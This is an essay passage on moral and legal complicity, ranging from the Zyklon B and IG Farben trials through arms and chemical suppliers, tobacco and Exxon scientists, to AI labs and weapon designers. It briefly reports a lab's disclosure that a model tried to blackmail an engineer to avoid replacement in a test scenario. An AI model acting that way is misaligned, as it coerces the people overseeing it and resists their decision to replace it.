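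The tribunal accepted that Degesch's gas had killed prisoners on a vast scale. But it held that knowing about large shipments to the camps did not prove knowing their purpose, because crowded and filthy camps needed a great deal of insecticide. It also found no good evidence that the three men had much influence over how Degesch was run, and it acquitted them over the gas.

Tesch's conviction is easy to reconcile with the Nuremberg ruling. Witnesses said he had written or talked about the killing, and he owned the business, whereas a committee member who attended occasional meetings was much less involved. Weinbacher's conviction is harder to reconcile. He had far more control than the committee members did, but the case that he knew about the killing depended heavily on an inference from his position and the shipments, and the American judges thought shipments proved little.

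The tribunal did convict 13 of the 23 IG Farben defendants on other counts. It found nine guilty of plundering property in occupied countries and five guilty over slave labour; Fritz ter Meer was convicted of both. The defendants pleaded necessity on the slave labour charge, saying that the Nazi state had imposed forced workers on them and would have punished them for refusing. The judges accepted this defence from managers who had only gone along with the state's programme, but not from those who had shown initiative, above all in building the company's plant at Auschwitz with prisoners from the camp. The longest sentences were eight years. Judge Paul Hebert dissented and would have convicted the rest of the managing board over slave labour as well.

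IG Farben's role also differed between the two charges. It was at most an accomplice to the SS's murders by gas, through a company it partly owned. But it used forced labour itself at its Auschwitz plant, so its managers could hardly claim not to know that their workers were forced labourers.

### Chemicals for Iraq and guns for Liberia

Tesch's lawyer had also argued that supplying a material with legitimate uses could not be a war crime. Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, made a similar argument sixty years later. In the 1980s he sold Iraq large quantities of thiodiglycol, a chemical used in making both textiles and mustard gas. Iraq dropped mustard gas on Iranians and its own Kurdish population.

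A court in The Hague convicted him in 2005 of complicity in war crimes and sentenced him to 15 years. The appeal court raised this to 17 years in 2007, and in 2009 the Dutch Supreme Court cut six months because the case had taken too long. The appeal judges concluded that he had known the chemical would go into mustard gas, and that Iraq, which was at war, could be expected to use it. His motive was money, and the judges did not require that he wanted anyone gassed.

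Both the trial court and the appeal court acquitted him of complicity in genocide. Genocide requires intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, at least in part, and an accomplice has to know that the principal has this intent. The trial judges thought the attacks on the Kurds amounted to genocide, but they found no proof that van Anraat had known what the Iraqi leadership intended. The same shipments made him an accomplice to chemical attacks as war crimes, but not to genocide. A supplier can know that his customer will do something terrible without knowing the intent behind it, so a court has to consider each crime separately.

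The case of Guus Kouwenhoven, another Dutch businessman, shows how uncertain these prosecutions can be. He ran timber companies in Liberia while Taylor was president. In 2006 a court in The Hague sentenced him to eight years in prison for breaking the United Nations arms embargo but acquitted him of war crimes. An appeal court found the witnesses unreliable and acquitted him of all charges in 2008. The Supreme Court ordered a new appeal hearing, and in 2017 a different appeal court sentenced him to 19 years for supplying arms and for complicity in war crimes. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 2018.

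In 2017 the judges found that a ship used by Kouwenhoven's timber business had brought in weapons for Taylor, that the business had helped to store and move them, and that some of its employees had joined the fighting. Kouwenhoven depended on Taylor for his logging rights. The court held that he had conditional intent, meaning that he had accepted a considerable chance that Taylor's forces would use the weapons to commit war crimes. By then Taylor's forces had a long reputation for atrocities, so he could not easily say he had trusted them not to commit more. He had also done much more than sell goods at a distance, which made it easier to prove that his help was substantial.

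### Why Stuttgart convicted the staff

The Hamburg officers convicted the owner and his deputy and acquitted the technician. A court in Stuttgart did roughly the opposite in 2019, when it tried former employees of Heckler and Koch, a German gun manufacturer, over several thousand G36 assault rifles the company had exported to Mexico in the 2000s.

German companies need a government licence to export weapons of war. Officials would not approve rifles for four Mexican states, including Guerrero and Chiapas, because of their human rights records. One company submitted certificates with its applications that named other states as the destination, but rifles went to police in the excluded states. A German court convicted a former sales manager and a former clerk of taking part in exports under licences obtained with false information. It gave them suspended sentences of 22 and 17 months and ordered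 the company to forfeit about €3.7 million. It acquitted three others, including two former managing directors, because it was not satisfied that they had known the certificates were false. Germany's Federal Court of Justice largely upheld the outcome in 2021.

The contrast with Hamburg comes mostly from the difference in offence. Tesch and Weinbacher stood trial for supplying the means of murder, so the court looked for people who controlled the supply and knew about the murders. In Stuttgart, the offence was deceiving the licensing authority. The people who had handled the certificates and dealt with the Mexican customer were the most likely to know the paperwork was false, and a clerk's work could be essential to the deception.

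The two courts also used very different standards to decide what senior people knew. The Hamburg officers were apparently willing to conclude that Weinbacher, a deputy who ran the office, must have known what it was doing. The Stuttgart judges wanted proof of what each director personally knew. Weinbacher might have lived under the Stuttgart standard, and the directors would have been in more danger if their judges had reasoned from "general atmosphere".

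The Stuttgart court also convicted nobody as an accomplice to a killing. Police in Iguala, Guerrero, had G36 rifles in 2014, when local officers and gang members abducted 43 students who then disappeared. Nobody at Heckler and Koch stood trial over the disappearances, and the sentences were light because the crime was an export offence. Courts can therefore punish a supplier for breaking licensing rules without having to decide what he knew about the eventual victims, which is a considerable practical advantage.

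### General sales in American law

American courts have dealt with suppliers who have millions of customers and know that some are criminals. The leading civil case is the Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). A gunman acting for the Islamic State (ISIS) killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub in 2017, and the family of one victim sued Facebook, Twitter and Google. The family relied on a statute that lets victims sue anyone who aids and abets an act of international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". They argued that the companies had known for years that ISIS was recruiting and raising money on their platforms, and had done too little to remove the group.

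Congress had told courts to follow *Halberstam v. Welch*, a 1983 decision about a woman who lived with a professional burglar. She kept the accounts for his stolen goods, and the court held her liable in damages when he killed a man during a burglary, although she had not known about the killing. *Halberstam* requires three things: the principal committed a wrong that caused injury, the helper was generally aware of playing a part in illegal activity, and the helper knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong. Whether help is substantial depends on six factors:

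- the nature of the wrong
- the amount of help
- whether the helper was present
- the helper's relationship with the wrongdoer
- the helper's state of mind
- how long the help lasted

The justices accepted that the family had alleged the first two elements, but unanimously rejected the claim on the third. They considered knowledge and substantial help together, so weaker evidence of one required stronger evidence of the other. The companies had offered ISIS the same service as everyone else, and their algorithms matched any content to any interested user. Nobody alleged that the gunman had used the platforms to plan the attack. The companies had failed to remove ISIS, but the family could identify no legal duty to cut off such customers. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* quotes the Court's worry that if such claims succeeded,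 "ordinary merchants could become liable for any misuse of their goods and services".

This goes beyond the simple knowledge test. The U.S. Supreme Court required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrong, though it did not require the companies to share ISIS's aims in every case. It also left room for liability where someone helps a criminal enterprise so systematically and intentionally that the help amounts to aiding every crime the enterprise commits.

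Gun makers have an additional defence. From the late 1990s Chicago and other cities sued them for the public costs of shootings, and in 2005 Congress responded with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act. The act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, bars most civil suits against makers and sellers of guns over harm from their criminal misuse. One exception allows suits against a dealer who supplies a gun to someone he knows, or should know, is likely to use it dangerously. Another allows suits over design defects, but if someone fired the gun in a deliberate crime, that crime counts as the sole legal cause of the injury, which leaves little room to argue that a safer design would have prevented the shooting.

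The most important exception applies when a company knowingly breaks a law on selling or marketing guns and the violation is a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause close enough to count in law. Plaintiffs have had some success using this exception against gun advertising. The Congressional Research Service notes that an early version of the Act would also have allowed suits for recklessness or gross negligence. Congress dropped that provision, so a gun maker can be grossly careless about criminal misuse and still have a defence that other manufacturers lack.

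Mexico tried to use the exception for knowing violations in a suit it filed in 2021. It claimed that 70% to 90% of the guns its police recovered at crime scenes came from the United States. In *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), it argued that gun companies had aided and abetted illegal sales by dealers. It said the companies knowingly supplied dealers who sold to traffickers, refused to control their distribution networks, and designed and marketed guns to appeal to the cartels. An appeals court had let the case proceed, calling the companies more like willing participants in the trafficking than passive observers.

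The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Elena Kagan wrote, in an opinion quoted by SCOTUSblog, that on Mexico's own account the manufacturers treated rogue dealers like honest ones, "selling to everyone, and on equivalent terms". Mexico had not identified any particular criminal sale that the companies assisted. Their failure to police the dealers was indifference rather than assistance. The Court thought the design choices proved nothing, because the guns Mexico complained about, including some with Spanish names, also had many lawful buyers.

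Kagan contrasted this with *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which the Court upheld a drug wholesaler's conviction. The wholesaler had sent a doctor in a small South Carolina town thousands of morphine tablets a month and encouraged him to buy more by offering discounts on large orders. Federal officials had already warned the company that doctors were using it to obtain drugs for illegal sale, and had told it how little morphine an ordinary practice needed. The case therefore involved one identifiable customer whose orders made no medical sense.

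Under these decisions, a supplier is not an accomplice merely because it knows that some customers will commit crimes. Almost any large seller knows that, and the justices were right to avoid a rule that would make accomplices of phone companies, banks and the postal service. But their approach gives a company little reason to find out which customers are dangerous. If it investigates and learns that a particular dealer supplies traffickers, its legal position gets worse. Criminal law limits this problem by treating deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge, but a company can stay ignorant without trying to.

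In both cases, the court was also deciding only whether the plaintiffs had alleged enough to go to trial, not whether the companies had behaved well. The gun makers might still be complicit to some degree on Lepora and Goodin's account, which requires only knowledge and some contribution.

### Three ways of supplying an AI model

Suppose an AI lab sells online access to a general-purpose model, and a criminal group uses it to write software that locks hospital computers until the hospitals pay a ransom.

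First, suppose the lab sells to everyone on the same terms. It knows from experience that some users will attempt crimes, but it doesn't know about this group. Under *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson*, it has almost certainly not aided and abetted the attack. The Hamburg charge would fail too, because it required knowledge of how the particular gas would be used. A Dutch prosecutor could try conditional intent, but Kouwenhoven was supplying one notorious client, whereas the chance that any given subscriber will attack a hospital is tiny. The lab might still face an ordinary negligence claim for leaving out obvious safeguards. The gun makers' Act would not protect it, because the Act covers only firearms, their parts and ammunition.

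In the second version, the lab's monitoring team notices the group's account, works out what the group is doing and reports it, but the lab keeps selling. This is much closer to Tesch on Uenzelmann's account, or to van Anraat. An American court would probably want to know whether the lab did anything active. If the lab merely failed to close one account among millions, it would cite *Taamneh* and argue that it had no duty to act. That argument would be weaker if a sales manager had read the report and then renewed the contract, raised the group's usage limits or offered it a discount, which is roughly what the morphine wholesaler did. A lab that runs the model on its own computers also keeps providing the help and can stop at any moment, whereas a gun maker can't do anything about a rifle it has already sold. That ought to count against the lab, though social media companies can cut off users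 too, and being able to do so did not make them liable.

The staff would be in different positions. The analyst who reported the account but had no power to close it resembles Drosihn, if Drosihn knew. The manager who renewed the account resembles Weinbacher, though the evidence against the manager is stronger. A chief executive who never saw the report could cite the Stuttgart acquittals, unless he had arranged not to see such reports.

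In the third version, the lab builds something for the group, such as a tool that finds hospitals with weak security and estimates how much each could pay. That looks like deliberate participation and would be strong evidence of purpose as well as knowledge, because an honest customer would have little use for such a tool. The engineer who built it could not use Drosihn's defence if he understood the order, because his own work would be what the lab supplied. But the tool has to be specific to the abuse. One that finds security flaws in any computer system has many lawful users, and the lab would defend it as the gun makers defended their designs.

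Victims may have no case even when a supplier built a feature to order. Members of Falun Gong, a religious movement that the Chinese government has suppressed, sued the technology company Cisco over a surveillance system known as Golden Shield. They alleged that Cisco had developed customised software that the authorities used to identify, arrest and torture believers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech*. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Puts Curbs on Human-Rights Suits in Cisco Win* reports that Cisco says it does not customise products to facilitate repression.

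The U.S. Supreme Court did not decide who was right in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026). The majority held that courts may not create new rights to sue for violations of international law under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring certain claims in American courts. It also held that the Torture Victim Protection Act allows suits against torturers but not against those who aid them. A lab that customised a model for a foreign government's secret police could therefore escape a suit by the victims under either statute, even if its purpose was clear. The ruling does not prevent criminal prosecutions, and it does not bind courts in countries such as the Netherlands, where van Anraat and Kouwenhoven were convicted.

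## Company scientists: knowledge and the duty to disclose it

Whether a company knew about a danger often depends on what its scientists told their managers. Those scientists may be the first people anywhere to see the evidence, so what they do with it affects how much blame they and the company bear.

A scientist who finds that a product is dangerous can report the danger to managers, keep quiet, help the company suppress the finding, or deny the danger in public. Denial is usually the worst, because the scientist knowingly deceives the public directly and, on Lepora and Goodin's account, may be a co-principal in the deception. A scientist who helps suppress the finding contributes to a deception that managers carry out, so the blame depends on how much the help mattered.

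Silence is harder to judge. The law rarely punishes people for failing to speak unless they had a duty to. But a toxicologist's job, like a lifeguard's, makes her silence worse than a bystander's. Reporting the danger to managers meets her duty to her employer but may leave customers unaware of it.

Richard De George, a philosopher who wrote a standard textbook on business ethics, set out when employees may go public and when they must. They may do so if the product threatens serious harm, they have told their superior, and they have tried the company's other internal channels. They must do so only if they also have documents that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to think that going public will bring the necessary change. The requirement for documents seems too lenient, because a company can relieve its staff of the duty to speak by keeping the documents from them.

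### The tobacco industry's research council

In January 1954, after several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, the big American cigarette companies promised in newspaper advertisements to pay for research on smoking and health. They set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which they renamed the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. A Scientific Advisory Board of outside scientists reviewed grant applications. Much of the money went to basic research on cancer and other diseases. This research was often respectable science, but it was unlikely to settle whether cigarettes caused those diseases.

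The council also funded "special projects", which bypassed the board's usual review. Company lawyers picked many of them because the results or the scientists might be useful in court. The US Department of Justice (2003) alleged that the lawyers recommended projects to the companies for approval and then administered them. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler listed the special projects among the joint research that the companies' executives and lawyers had directed.

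A biologist with an ordinary grant and a scientist on a special project both took tobacco money, but they don't deserve the same blame. The biologist could study what he liked and publish what he found. He mainly gave the companies respectability, since they could cite his work as proof that they were investigating. A scientist who accepted a special project, knowing that lawyers had chosen it, had much more reason to suspect its purpose. If he then testified that the link with cancer was unproven, he contributed directly to the companies' defence. If he believed what he said, he was not lying, but he could still have been negligent about the evidence.

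Kessler heard the government's case over nine months. The US District Court for the District of Columbia recalled in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2016) that she had made more than 4,000 findings of fact and found "overwhelming evidence" of an illegal racketeering enterprise (roughly, an organisation that repeatedly commits fraud). She found fraud in most, but not all, of the areas the government had alleged. An appeals court unanimously upheld her finding of liability and almost all of her remedies in 2009, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids.

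Part of the fraud concerned science. The Nation's *Big Tobacco and the Historians* quotes Kessler's conclusion that the companies "suppressed research, they destroyed documents" and manipulated nicotine to keep people addicted. R.J. Reynolds closed its animal laboratory in 1970 and dismissed the scientists who had been studying smoke and lung disease there. In 1984, Philip Morris closed a laboratory that was studying nicotine.

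The defendants were all companies or industry bodies, so Kessler did not have to decide how much any individual scientist was to blame. But disclosure helped one company, Liggett, a small manufacturer that had broken with the rest of the industry in the 1990s by admitting that smoking causes cancer and handing over documents. The US District Court for the District of Columbia exempted Liggett from the remedies in its *Final Judgment and Remedial Order*.

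### Victor DeNoble and Jeffrey Wigand

Victor DeNoble, an experimental psychologist, ran the nicotine laboratory that Philip Morris closed. The company hired him in 1980 to help find a substitute for nicotine that would have the same effect on the brain but do less harm to the heart. He told Kessler's court in *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D* that he took the job because he thought the company wanted to make its product safer.

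His best-known experiment gave rats a choice of two levers, one that did nothing and one that injected nicotine into a vein. The rats kept pressing for nicotine, and pressed more often when he reduced the dose. He then gave some of them a drug that blocks nicotine's effects in the brain, and they stopped. Rats given a drug that blocks its effects only outside the brain kept pressing, which showed that they were pressing for the effects in the brain.

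The rats' willingness to give themselves nicotine did not prove that it is addictive. Nicotine was a weak reward compared with cocaine, and DeNoble saw no change in the rats' behaviour when he took it away. But rats giving themselves a drug is one of the standard signs that people may abuse it, and Philip Morris was publicly denying that cigarettes were addictive.

DeNoble reported his results to his managers constantly, and in 1982 he presented them at the company's headquarters in New York. He recalled a senior executive asking why he should "risk a billion dollar industry on rats pressing a lever". The company restricted his written reports to directors and above. In January 1983 it let him submit a paper on the experiment, and a journal accepted it, with publication due that September. In July his managers told him to withdraw it. They also barred him from presenting the work at a conference,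 and he complied with both orders.

His managers had also asked him to review statements by public health bodies that nicotine was addictive, and to write as an outside academic who knew nothing of the company's own research. They wanted a response ready in case someone had to answer in public. The reviews may have been accurate in what they said, but they helped the company argue about addiction without mentioning what it knew.

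DeNoble left in April 1984. Philip Morris later accused him and his colleague Paul Mele of breaching their confidentiality agreements and threatened them with action. When investigators from the Food and Drug Administration contacted him in 1994, he told them he was bound to secrecy. He testified to Congress that April, after the company agreed to release him.

DeNoble reported the danger, helped slightly to suppress it, kept mostly quiet for a decade and then disclosed it. The managers who ordered the withdrawal deserve more blame for the suppression than DeNoble, because they made the decision and he would have risked his job by refusing. His silence is more troubling, since many people took up smoking in those ten years. But because the company held most of the documents, De George would probably have said that DeNoble was permitted to speak but not obliged to.

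Jeffrey Wigand, who had been much more senior, was head of research at Brown & Williamson from 1989 until the company fired him in 1993. He alleged that it used ammonia compounds to strengthen the effect of nicotine, that a lawyer had cut damaging material from the minutes of a scientific meeting, and that it had kept a toxic flavouring in its pipe tobacco after he objected. He testified in a Mississippi lawsuit in 1995, and CBS broadcast an interview with him in 1996 after first holding it back for fear of being sued. The company denied his claims, sued him for breach of confidence and circulated a dossier of about 500 pages attacking his character. It dropped the suit as part of the industry's settlement negotiations.

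A head of research has more power than a laboratory scientist to change what the company does, so he bears more responsibility while he stays. Wigand says he tried to make changes and failed. Like DeNoble, he spoke publicly only after losing his job. That was late, but he took considerable risks, and it would be odd to blame him more harshly than colleagues who knew the same things and never spoke.

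### The historians who testified for the companies

By the 2000s the tobacco companies had largely stopped arguing in court that the link between smoking and cancer was unproven. They argued instead that everybody had known about it for decades, so smokers had chosen the risk. To support this argument, they needed historians who could show juries that local newspapers had run stories about the dangers. The Nation counted forty historians who had testified for the industry and three who had testified against it.

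One of the three, Louis Kyriakoudes, studied the testimony of eighteen experts in twenty-seven trials. He concluded that the companies' historians hardly mentioned the industry in their account of smoking. They had not examined its archives, which were available online and documented its efforts to mislead the public. Another of the three, Allan Brandt of Harvard, thought the testimony of Kenneth Ludmerer, a historian of medicine, bordered on historical malpractice because Ludmerer had never published on tobacco.

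Ludmerer said he had hoped the industry would lose but thought it honourable to stand up for doing history properly. He estimated his fees at about $500,000. Michael Parrish, who had worked on five cases, said he didn't do it just for the money and thought smokers should take more personal responsibility. Critics who testified against the industry also earned fees. Robert Proctor of Stanford averaged about $40,000 a year, and Kyriakoudes made $75,000 in one year.

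Both sides took money, so the fees alone can't settle who behaved badly. A historian can fairly testify that a newspaper reported the dangers in 1955, if it did. The stronger complaint is that the testimony left out the decades the industry spent telling smokers the opposite. A jury deciding what smokers knew needs to hear about both, and a historian who presents only the newspaper warnings helps to mislead it, even if every sentence is true.

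Richard Abrams of Berkeley was sympathetic to the tobacco companies' case for the years after 1965 but wanted to read their records on the earlier period. When their lawyers offered to send him a selection instead, he turned the work down. Birte Pfleger, a graduate student, earned $25 an hour searching newspapers for warnings about smoking. She asked what the research was for, but the professor who hired her never really explained. She said she would have refused if she had known. She contributed a little to the companies' defence, but it is hard to call her ignorance culpable because she had asked.

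### What Exxon's scientists forecast

Exxon's scientists are nearly the opposite case, because they made good forecasts and published some of them. In 1977 James Black, a senior scientist, told the company's top managers that burning fossil fuels was the most likely way in which people were changing the climate. The next year he wrote that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 2 to 3°C, and that the world had perhaps five to ten years before it might have to make hard decisions about energy. From 1979 Exxon used instruments on a tanker to measure carbon dioxide in the air and the sea. By the early 1980s its researchers were building climate models and publishing the results in scientific journals.

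*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), by Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes, compares later temperatures with every known projection that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 in internal documents and journal articles. Some of these projections came from outside researchers whose work the scientists had passed on.

Each projection was tested in two ways, because a forecast can fail if the company's scientists misunderstood how the climate responds to carbon dioxide or if they misjudged how much people would emit. One test compared forecast and actual warming over time, and the other adjusted for the difference between expected and actual changes in greenhouse gases and other influences. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the test. On average they forecast 0.20°C of warming per decade, give or take 0.04°C,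 which matched independent academic and government projections.

Supran and his colleagues also calculated a skill score, on which 100% is a perfect forecast and 0% is no better than assuming temperatures will not change. The company's own models averaged 72%. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%. ExxonMobil responded that people who say "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions.

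The 1982 forecast turned out to be right in 2023, but it was uncertain when it was made, and the scientists gave wide ranges. The company's managers still had good reason to take it seriously, because scientists outside the company were forecasting much the same thing. The managers had no good reason to tell the public that the science was too weak to act on.

### Whether the forecasters share blame for the denial

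In *From Big Oil to Big Green* (2022), the political geographer Marco Grasso argues that fossil fuel companies kept selling a product they knew to be harmful when they could have acted differently, and that they also worked to obscure the science. He concludes that they have a moral duty to make reparation to those harmed by climate change and to end their own dependence on fossil fuels. In a 2023 article, Grasso and Richard Heede estimated the reparations. They assigned a third of the expected cost of fossil fuel emissions to producers and the rest to governments and consumers, and calculated that 21 leading companies owed about $5.4 trillion for 2025 to 2050.

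The equal thirds are open to doubt, but the argument about knowledge is strong. It implies that the better the scientists did their job, the more blameworthy the company became for its later denials, because their accurate forecasts removed its excuse of ignorance. That is no reason to blame the scientists, most of whom had no part in the advertisements and could not easily have predicted them in 1980. They resemble the two siblings in Collins and de Haan's example who did not know that the eldest would beat up the bully.

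Exxon's scientists did help the company by lending it credibility on climate change. In 1982 Roger Cohen, who managed some of the research, wrote that Exxon should continue it partly to gain the credentials to speak with authority. Exxon could later use that authority to cast doubt on climate science. But in the same letter Cohen said that Exxon had an ethical responsibility to let its scientists publish. Publication is a substantial defence of the scientists, since it gave outsiders the means to contradict the company.

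Scientists who stayed on into the 1990s are harder to excuse, because by then they could see that the company's public statements conflicted with their own papers. Their standing might have allowed them to influence the company, and Collins and de Haan count influence that people could reasonably have used but didn't. Martin Hoffert, a physicist who had consulted for Exxon in the 1980s, told Congress in 2019 that the company had spread doubt about findings its own research had confirmed, but such a statement would have mattered more twenty years earlier.

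After Cohen retired, he studied the evidence for dangerous man-made warming again and decided it was flimsy. Most climate scientists would say he was badly wrong, but if he believed it, he was not lying when he said so. Publicly denying a dangerous finding is the worst response to it only when the person knows the finding is true or has avoided finding out.

### Heather Douglas on foreseeable harm

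Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, argues in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (2003) that scientists share everyone's duty not to be reckless or negligent. She rejects the view, held by some scientists, that their job is to discover things and that other people must decide what to do with them. Scientists could escape the duty, she argues, only if knowledge were so valuable that no harm could outweigh it, or if somebody else took the duty over. She denies that knowledge is that valuable, and says that outsiders usually cannot foresee the consequences of research as well as the people doing it, unless they supervise it so closely that scientists lose the freedom they prize. The duty covers what a reasonable colleague could have foreseen, but not every use that anyone later makes of the work.

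Douglas also applies this to how scientists interpret evidence. In one of her examples, three groups of pathologists examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic chemical, and counted different numbers of tumours. Many of the slides were borderline. Calling a borderline growth harmless may leave people exposed to a poison, while calling it cancer may impose needless costs on industry. Douglas thinks scientists can legitimately consider those consequences when deciding how much evidence to demand, but not reject a result because it is unwelcome.

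A company scientist can do wrong without hiding or inventing anything, by asking for overwhelming proof of danger and accepting thin proof of safety. Much of the tobacco industry's science had this fault. When an AI lab tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon and the results are ambiguous, its evaluators must likewise decide whether they would rather risk calling a dangerous model safe or a safe model dangerous. Their employer has a strong commercial interest in that decision.

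### Technology money in universities

In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla argued that large technology companies, like tobacco companies before them, fund academics to look socially responsible, influence universities, steer what individual scientists study, and find sympathetic experts. They looked up the funding of computer science professors at four leading universities, including MIT and Stanford. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had taken money from large technology companies.

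The figure shows that the money is widespread, but not that it changed anyone's conclusions. There is better evidence of such an effect for tobacco. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) examined 106 review articles on second-hand smoke. Among reviews whose authors had links to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that second-hand smoke was not harmful, compared with 13% of the others. The Abdallas present no comparable evidence for AI.

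There are other objections. Technology companies fund a great deal of research unrelated to whether their products are harmful, such as work on faster chips. Their products also have large benefits, so a scientist who wants the company to succeed can still care about harm. And universities would struggle to train the largest models without company money or computers. These points weaken the comparison with the special projects, which lawyers chose for their value in court. They weaken the comparison with the ordinary grants less, since those also paid for respectable science and still helped the companies by directing attention elsewhere. Company funding is most worrying when it goes to academics who advise governments on regulating their own funders.

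### Unwelcome findings inside AI labs

The clearest early parallel to DeNoble's withdrawn paper comes from Google. In 2020 managers told Timnit Gebru, who helped lead its AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google employees' names from it. She objected and lost her job. Google said the paper had not met its standards and it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru said the company had fired her. Unlike DeNoble's paper, hers came out within months.

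In December 2025 *Wired* reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the economic harms of AI, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left in recent months. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message, according to *Wired*, that the team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and advocating for the company. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should take responsibility for outcomes and build solutions as well as publish on hard subjects. OpenAI said the team did rigorous work and its scope had grown.

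Several of *Wired*'s sources were anonymous, and nobody has produced a finished study that OpenAI suppressed. If the account is right, OpenAI's conduct was milder than in DeNoble's case, in which managers withdrew a paper that a journal had already accepted. But discouraging research may be more effective than censoring it, because a study that nobody starts leaves no manuscript for a court to find.

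The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of papers and could hold back some work on generative AI for six months. Much of the tightening was meant to keep useful techniques from competitors, which is ordinary commercial secrecy. A former employee said the company had blocked a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT, though a person close to DeepMind said the company did not block papers on security flaws.

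The allegation most like the tobacco case concerns Meta, which trains AI models, but the research was on social media. In court filings that Reuters reported in November 2025, American school districts alleged that Meta had ended a study after finding that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed and anxious. An employee had reportedly worried that keeping quiet about the findings would look like what tobacco companies did. Meta said it stopped the study because the method was flawed.

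Labs also publish findings that embarrass them. In May 2025, on the day it launched Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that the model frequently tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced in an invented test scenario. No cigarette company disclosed anything comparable about a product on the day it launched. Labs do have a better reason than tobacco companies to keep some details secret, since publishing the exact steps by which a model helped to design a weapon could help someone build it. But a lab can withhold those steps and still disclose that the model was able to provide them.

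### Choosing not to find out

A lab that fears what a test might show can avoid a dangerous finding by not running the test. The criminal-law rule against deliberately avoiding the truth, known as wilful blindness, only partly addresses this. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), it applies to people who believed a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid learning it. It would cover a research director who cancels a test because he expects it to show that a model can hack banks, but not one who skips the test to save time and never thinks about the result. The second director may well be negligent, though.

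*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) provides some evidence on how ordinary people judge such developers. British and American volunteers read about an AI system that hacked hundreds of accounts at an imaginary bank, then rated the user, the AI and the developer from 0 to 100. In one version, which 81 people judged, the developer's own tests had shown that the system could suggest ways to attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, which 78 people judged, the developer had not tested the system enough, and experts said that proper tests could have anticipated the failure.

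| Average rating of the developer | Ignored its test results | Did not test sufficiently |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the harm | 77.9 | 81.8 |
| Blame | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| Ability to foresee the harm | 80.8 | 61.7 |

Participants thought the developer that had not tested properly was less able to foresee the harm than the one that had ignored a warning, but they blamed the two about equally. Only the difference in foresight was statistically significant. Apparently they judged the first developer partly by what it should have found out.

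This is suggestive, but the two stories differed in other ways. In the first, a malicious user told the AI to break into the bank. In the second, the user asked it only to "generate money quickly" and then went grocery shopping. Participants rated the malicious user's blame at 87.5 and the careless user's at 36.4, so the malicious user may have drawn some blame away from the developer that ignored its results. The lack of a significant difference also doesn't show that people blame the two developers equally, because with samples of this size the true gap could plausibly be anything from about 4 points in one direction to 13 in the other.

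It is also unclear whether the second developer avoided testing *because* it feared the answer, so Carro and Lagnado measured reactions to something closer to negligence than to wilful blindness. A better experiment would keep the user the same and vary only why the developer lacked the results. It could also separate the developer into individual employees. If a lab's evaluator asks to run a test and a manager refuses, the evaluator has done what DeNoble did when he reported to his superiors, and most of the blame for the missing result belongs to the manager.

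## Engineers: responsibility for what a design does

A company scientist may deserve blame for hiding a danger, but an engineer may have built that danger into the product. Still, engineers aren't responsible for everything people do with their work. Hardly anyone blames the designer of a lorry that a terrorist drives into a crowd, though many people would blame the designer of a landmine that killed someone. The difference seems to be what each object was for and what its designer could expect.

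### John Forge's case against designing weapons

John Forge, a philosopher of science at the University of Sydney, thinks that nobody should design weapons at all. His case rests on a distinction discussed in *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Galliott and Forge, 2021). An object's *primary* purpose is what its designer means it to do, which for an assault rifle is to kill or injure. A *derivative* purpose depends on the primary one. A guard can stop an intruder by pointing a rifle at him only because the rifle could kill him. A *secondary* purpose is accidental, as when a soldier puts a flower in the barrel to cheer up the barracks. Forge always holds designers responsible for the primary purpose, but he does not blame a lorry's designer when someone rams a crowd with it, because that is a secondary use.

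His argument has four premises:

1. Weapons are means to harm, because harming people is their primary purpose.
2. Harming people is wrong unless it prevents at least as much harm, and knowingly providing the means to harm needs the same justification.
3. Other people can copy a design for decades, and the designer cannot know or control how they will use it.
4. No weapon is inherently defensive, so the designer can't avoid the problem by choosing a safe kind of weapon.

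Forge concludes that no designer can have the justification that the second premise demands.

In *No Consolation For Kalashnikov*, Forge argues that the rule against unjustified harm also applies to people who knowingly supply the means of doing it. He calls this the means principle, and it is his reply to a weapons researcher who might say that she goes to the laboratory, does her calculations and hurts nobody.

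The third premise depends on the difference between a weapon and its design. Forge thinks Soviet factories were right to build T-34 tanks to fight the German invasion. But the Soviet army later used tanks of the same design to crush uprisings in East Germany in 1953 and Hungary in 1956. Even if a factory stops making a weapon, its design can't be withdrawn. Nazi killing squads used Paul Mauser's 1898 rifle, still a standard German infantry weapon, for mass shootings in the Soviet Union more than forty years after he designed it.

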